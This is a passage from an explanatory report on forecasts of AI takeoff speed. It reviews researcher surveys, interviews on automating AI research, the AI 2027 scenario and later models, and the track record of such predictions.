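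Limits on using AI differ from limits on developing it. Cunningham and colleagues think politics and regulation could substantially slow the deployment of AI even if its feedback loop became strong enough to sustain itself. A rule that kept AI out of hospitals and courts would eventually reduce the revenue that pays for chips, but it wouldn't stop a company from using the same AI to design the next one.

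Governments would have to know about progress inside a company before they could slow it. Companies now use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some. Chan and colleagues found that current reporting laws either don't properly cover the use of AI in AI research or don't specify what companies must report. They propose standard reports to governments and auditors on how much research AI does and how fast it is improving. They also want officials to prepare their responses in advance, because ordinary policymaking would be too slow once an intelligence explosion had started.

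Rival states might act faster than lawmakers. Chan and colleagues warn that a country could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one during an intelligence explosion, and that rivals who foresee this might threaten or take pre-emptive action. Such action might slow a takeoff by damaging data centres or cutting off chip supplies. Governments that fear it could also hide their AI projects and speed them up.

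## Surveys and forecasts

Most published forecasts give only a date for the arrival of human-level AI. They are often mistaken for forecasts of what will follow, but the arrival date has no bearing on how soon superintelligence would come after it. Someone might expect human-level AI in 2060 and superintelligence a month later, or human-level AI next year and no superintelligence at all.

### What AI researchers expect after human-level AI

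AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers about both questions since 2016. It presents them with an argument for an intelligence explosion: if AI systems do nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years. In the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which had 738 respondents, the median respondent gave this argument an "about even chance" of being broadly correct. About 54% of respondents put the chance above 40%, compared with 51% in 2016.

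The median respondent in 2022 also gave a 60% chance that machines would be "vastly better than humans at all professions" within 30 years of human-level AI, and an 80% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically in that time, for example tenfold. These answers don't settle how fast takeoff would be, because a 60% chance within 30 years is compatible with a takeoff of one month or 29 years.

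Müller and Bostrom (2025), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, report an older survey that also asked about a shorter period. The experts answered in 2012 and 2013, several years before the first GPT model. The median respondent gave a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years of human-level AI and a 75% chance within 30 years. Most of these experts therefore expected a takeoff, but not a sudden one.

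AI Impacts also starts its 30-year period late. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines "high-level machine intelligence" as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A machine that beats people even at its weakest tasks may already be far ahead of them at most intellectual work, so part of the takeoff would be over before the 30 years began.

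For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts put nearly all its earlier questions to 2,778 researchers. It published the latest edition in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts invited people who had published at six leading AI venues, about 10% replied, and 1,580 responses remained after it removed people invited by mistake. Respondents gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042. When AI Impacts asked when machines could do every occupation, they gave a 50% chance by 2098.

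Both dates concern when human-level AI arrives, but the 56-year gap between them is a reason to be cautious about the survey's other answers too. A machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation, yet asking about occupations instead of tasks produced a very different date. AI Impacts can't fully explain the difference. Its sample probably also has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, who have seen the most automation, because those companies now publish less at these venues.

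### Interviews about automated research

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers about the reasons for their views, conducted in August and September 2025. They included seven researchers at leading AI companies, four who had left such companies, and nine academics. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, though technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 interviews.

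Most of the researchers expected AI to speed up programming first, then handle parts of a research project under human direction, and finally run whole projects. They disagreed about what would come next and how hard the last step would be. Researchers at the companies mostly thought steady improvement would be enough, while academics more often thought a conceptual breakthrough would be needed.

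Fifteen of the 25 interviewees distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already produce any number of ideas. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues later tested failed similarly, doing all the engineering but misjudging their results. Interviewees raised compute as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. These disagreements are about how much further progress each discovery makes possible, and whether more AI labour can replace judgement and experiments.

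Company researchers have more first-hand evidence. One said that people inside the companies had watched two years of objections turn out to be false. But companies also have investors to impress, and they attract people who already believe in rapid progress. Academics have the opposite incentive. One interviewee said that raising the subject could make a researcher look like a crackpot. The split between the two groups therefore reflects incentives and self-selection as well as differences in what they know.

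The sample was small and not random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, found some of them through personal contacts, and used Claude to sort some of the answers. They make no claim about what AI researchers in general believe.

### Forecasters who expect less

In a pilot study in August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting world events) how likely it was that AI progress would triple in speed by 2029. The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters.

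Davidson and Houlden gave a much higher figure than these, 60%, for fitting more than three years of progress into one, but they assumed that AI had already taken over all the research. METR's forecasters also had to judge whether that would happen in time. Somebody who accepted the 60% and gave a one-in-three chance of full automation by 2029 would answer 20% if full automation were the only route to such a speed-up. The experts and superforecasters may therefore disagree about how soon AI can do the research, the strength of the feedback, or both.

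The Forecasting Research Institute runs a larger panel. According to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article, the institute asks experts, experienced forecasters and the public for specific predictions about AI, then measures their accuracy. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median 80% chance that human-level AI, on a demanding definition, will exist before 2100. If it does, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Someone who gives these late dates could still expect a very fast takeoff afterwards.

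Other sceptics doubt the takeoff itself. Naam, for example, thinks the feedback loop is several times too weak to sustain itself.

### AI 2027 and the model that replaced it

The best-known forecast of a fast takeoff is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project. In the story, AI takes over programming and then AI research during 2027, and an intelligence explosion follows. A co-author puts the scenario's takeoff to superintelligence at about a year. The team had asked AI researchers how much faster they would work with many AI helpers but no extra compute. Most said somewhat faster, and the team let these gains compound.

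According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, 2027 was Kokotajlo's single most likely year but was never the whole team's central estimate. His median had already moved to 2028, and other members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. The post suggests reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast outcome, meaning that about four in five possible futures would be slower.

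In December 2025 the group released a new model with three stages. AI first automates coding and then research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and interpreting results. The third stage is a possible intelligence explosion. Faster coding can't add many experiments once all the chips are in use, but better taste makes more of the experiments useful. How long the last stage takes depends largely on whether taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find, and nobody has measured either rate well.

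AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecast full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model, largely because the group expected smaller speed-ups before that point. Isshiki (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, gives the new central dates as May 2031 for an automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence.

The 38 months between these dates are not a forecast of takeoff speed, because part of the interval comes before human-level AI. An automated coder can still lack research taste and many other abilities. Subtracting one central date from another can also misstate the typical interval. Suppose a model has three equally likely runs, in which AI automates coding in 2028, 2031 and 2033, and superintelligence follows in 2034, 2032 and 2034. The median dates are 2031 and 2034, three years apart, but the interval is only one year in two of the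 three runs.

Newspapers reported the new dates as a retreat. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo as saying that things seemed to be going somewhat slower than in the scenario. The group accepted that its estimates had changed, but objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that several newspapers had made the change look larger than it was by comparing its old most likely year with its new median.

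The group moved its dates slightly earlier in August 2026 (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). It moved them much earlier in November, after METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Mowshowitz quotes the new forecasts in *Quickly, There's No Time*. The group thinks an AI that can take over all AI research will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, previously had a median of about 2030. Group members also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Such an AI would be roughly at human level in this report's sense, or somewhat above it, so even these forecasts are mostly about when human-level AI will arrive.

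The group estimates that the AI-driven speed-up is now five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Ten months earlier, Kokotajlo had thought events were running behind the scenario. Both judgements can be fair, because he made the earlier one before the models behind METR's finding existed, but a grade that changes so quickly is weak evidence about the parts of the scenario still to come. METR's own range shows how uncertain any extrapolation is. Progress that would take three years at the old pace would take 28 months if Anthropic is moving 1.3 times as fast, and 12 months if three times as fast.

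Mowshowitz puts the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and thinks some people are overreacting. He reports that Paul Christiano, who long argued for a gradual takeoff, now expects very rapid progress very soon and wants a pause.

### The case that an explosion is possible

Chan and colleagues, a group of 22 that includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, are more cautious. They think a software-driven intelligence explosion is possible, but they call the evidence preliminary and give no overall probability. They think the evidence suggests that neither diminishing returns nor hard-to-automate tasks would necessarily prevent an explosion. They call the evidence on compute mixed, expect data to be a bigger obstacle in some fields than in others, and know of no direct evidence on how much slow steps such as training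 runs would hold research back.

Chan and colleagues first estimate how large an AI workforce could be. OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, a day. If one day of a researcher's work takes about 500,000 tokens, that output is equivalent to the work of 20 million researchers. They allow for a tenfold error either way and assume that expert-level AI would need no more computing power to run than today's models.

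They then calculate how fast progress could accelerate after full automation. They set λ, the effect of extra researchers, to 1.40 and β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, to 1.01, using averages of earlier estimates for three fields of AI research. The first doubling of software efficiency takes 4.5 months, and each later one takes about 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as today.

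A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high, because extra researchers usually duplicate some of one another's work. It means that doubling the workforce makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden's median estimate was that doubling it makes progress only 23% faster. Even if r is still about 1.4, that figure means a tenfold speed-up would take about six years instead of 17 months. By then, efficiency would have risen almost a trillionfold, which may be more than software allows.

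Chan and colleagues ignore limits on compute and data in this calculation, and the 90% ranges for r in two of the three fields extend below 1. Two of the 22, Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, also wrote much of the earlier analysis of this question, so the group's authority adds less independent support than a reader might expect from the list of names.

### How good the forecasts have been

AI researchers have mostly expected slower progress than occurred. The year by which they gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving was 2061 in AI Impacts' 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest edition. Forecasters shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, so if the date keeps moving the same way, they have probably been underreacting to new information. The Forecasting Research Institute likewise says in *What Experts and Superforecasters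 Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 survey that asked the institute's panel of experts whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are a handful of famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize. A quarter of the experts put the chance at about 81% or higher, and another quarter put it at about 30% or lower. In November 2026, Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of these problems, in a form that a computer can check. If mathematicians accept the proof, it came 14 years before the survey's deadline. But AI gets its clearest feedback in mathematics, so the result is weaker evidence about work that depends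 on judgement.

Other forecasts have been too early. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine before 2000. According to HotNews.ro, Malcolm Murray, an author of the International AI Safety Report, told the Guardian in January 2026 that many people had lengthened their timelines over the past year because AI performed so unevenly. A forecaster can underestimate AI's test scores and also overestimate how soon it will cope with messy work, and correcting only one of these errors may make the other worse.

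METR's finding then surprised people who had recently become more cautious. Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance to the acceleration seen in benchmark trends and other observations. One miss doesn't prove that someone is a bad forecaster, since events given a 4% chance should happen one time in 25. METR's pilot will also provide little evidence about who forecasts better. If AI progress becomes three times as fast by 2029, the result will favour the experts' 20% forecast over the superforecasters' 8% by 2.5 to 1; otherwise, it will favour the superforecasters by only 1.15 to 1.

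None of these results tests a forecast of the takeoff itself. Weather forecasters can check their predictions every day, but nobody has ever seen human-level AI turn into superintelligence. A good record on benchmark scores shows that a forecaster can follow a trend, but people disagree about whether the trend will change when AI does the research.

### Why agreement would not settle the question

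In the podcast episode *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez says the METR report changed the minds of experts who had thought recursive self-improvement was further off. They may be right, but they all changed their views because of one document, and most of its key evidence is redacted. If METR misread Anthropic's data, the forecasters who rely on the report are wrong for the same reason, so their agreement adds almost no evidence beyond METR's own assessment.

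Experts could also agree on a probability for different reasons. One might give a fast takeoff only a 30% chance because chips are scarce, another because governments will intervene, and a third because intelligence can't rise much above the human level. New chip factories should change the first person's mind but not the others'. An average of their answers leaves out these reasons, so the interviews by Field and colleagues are in some ways more useful than a survey 60 times as large.

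Opinions are more direct evidence about how society will respond, because people act on them. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Researchers can't impose this on their employers, but companies need researchers, at least until AI can replace them. A widely believed forecast of a fast takeoff could therefore help prevent one, or it could start a race to build superintelligence first.
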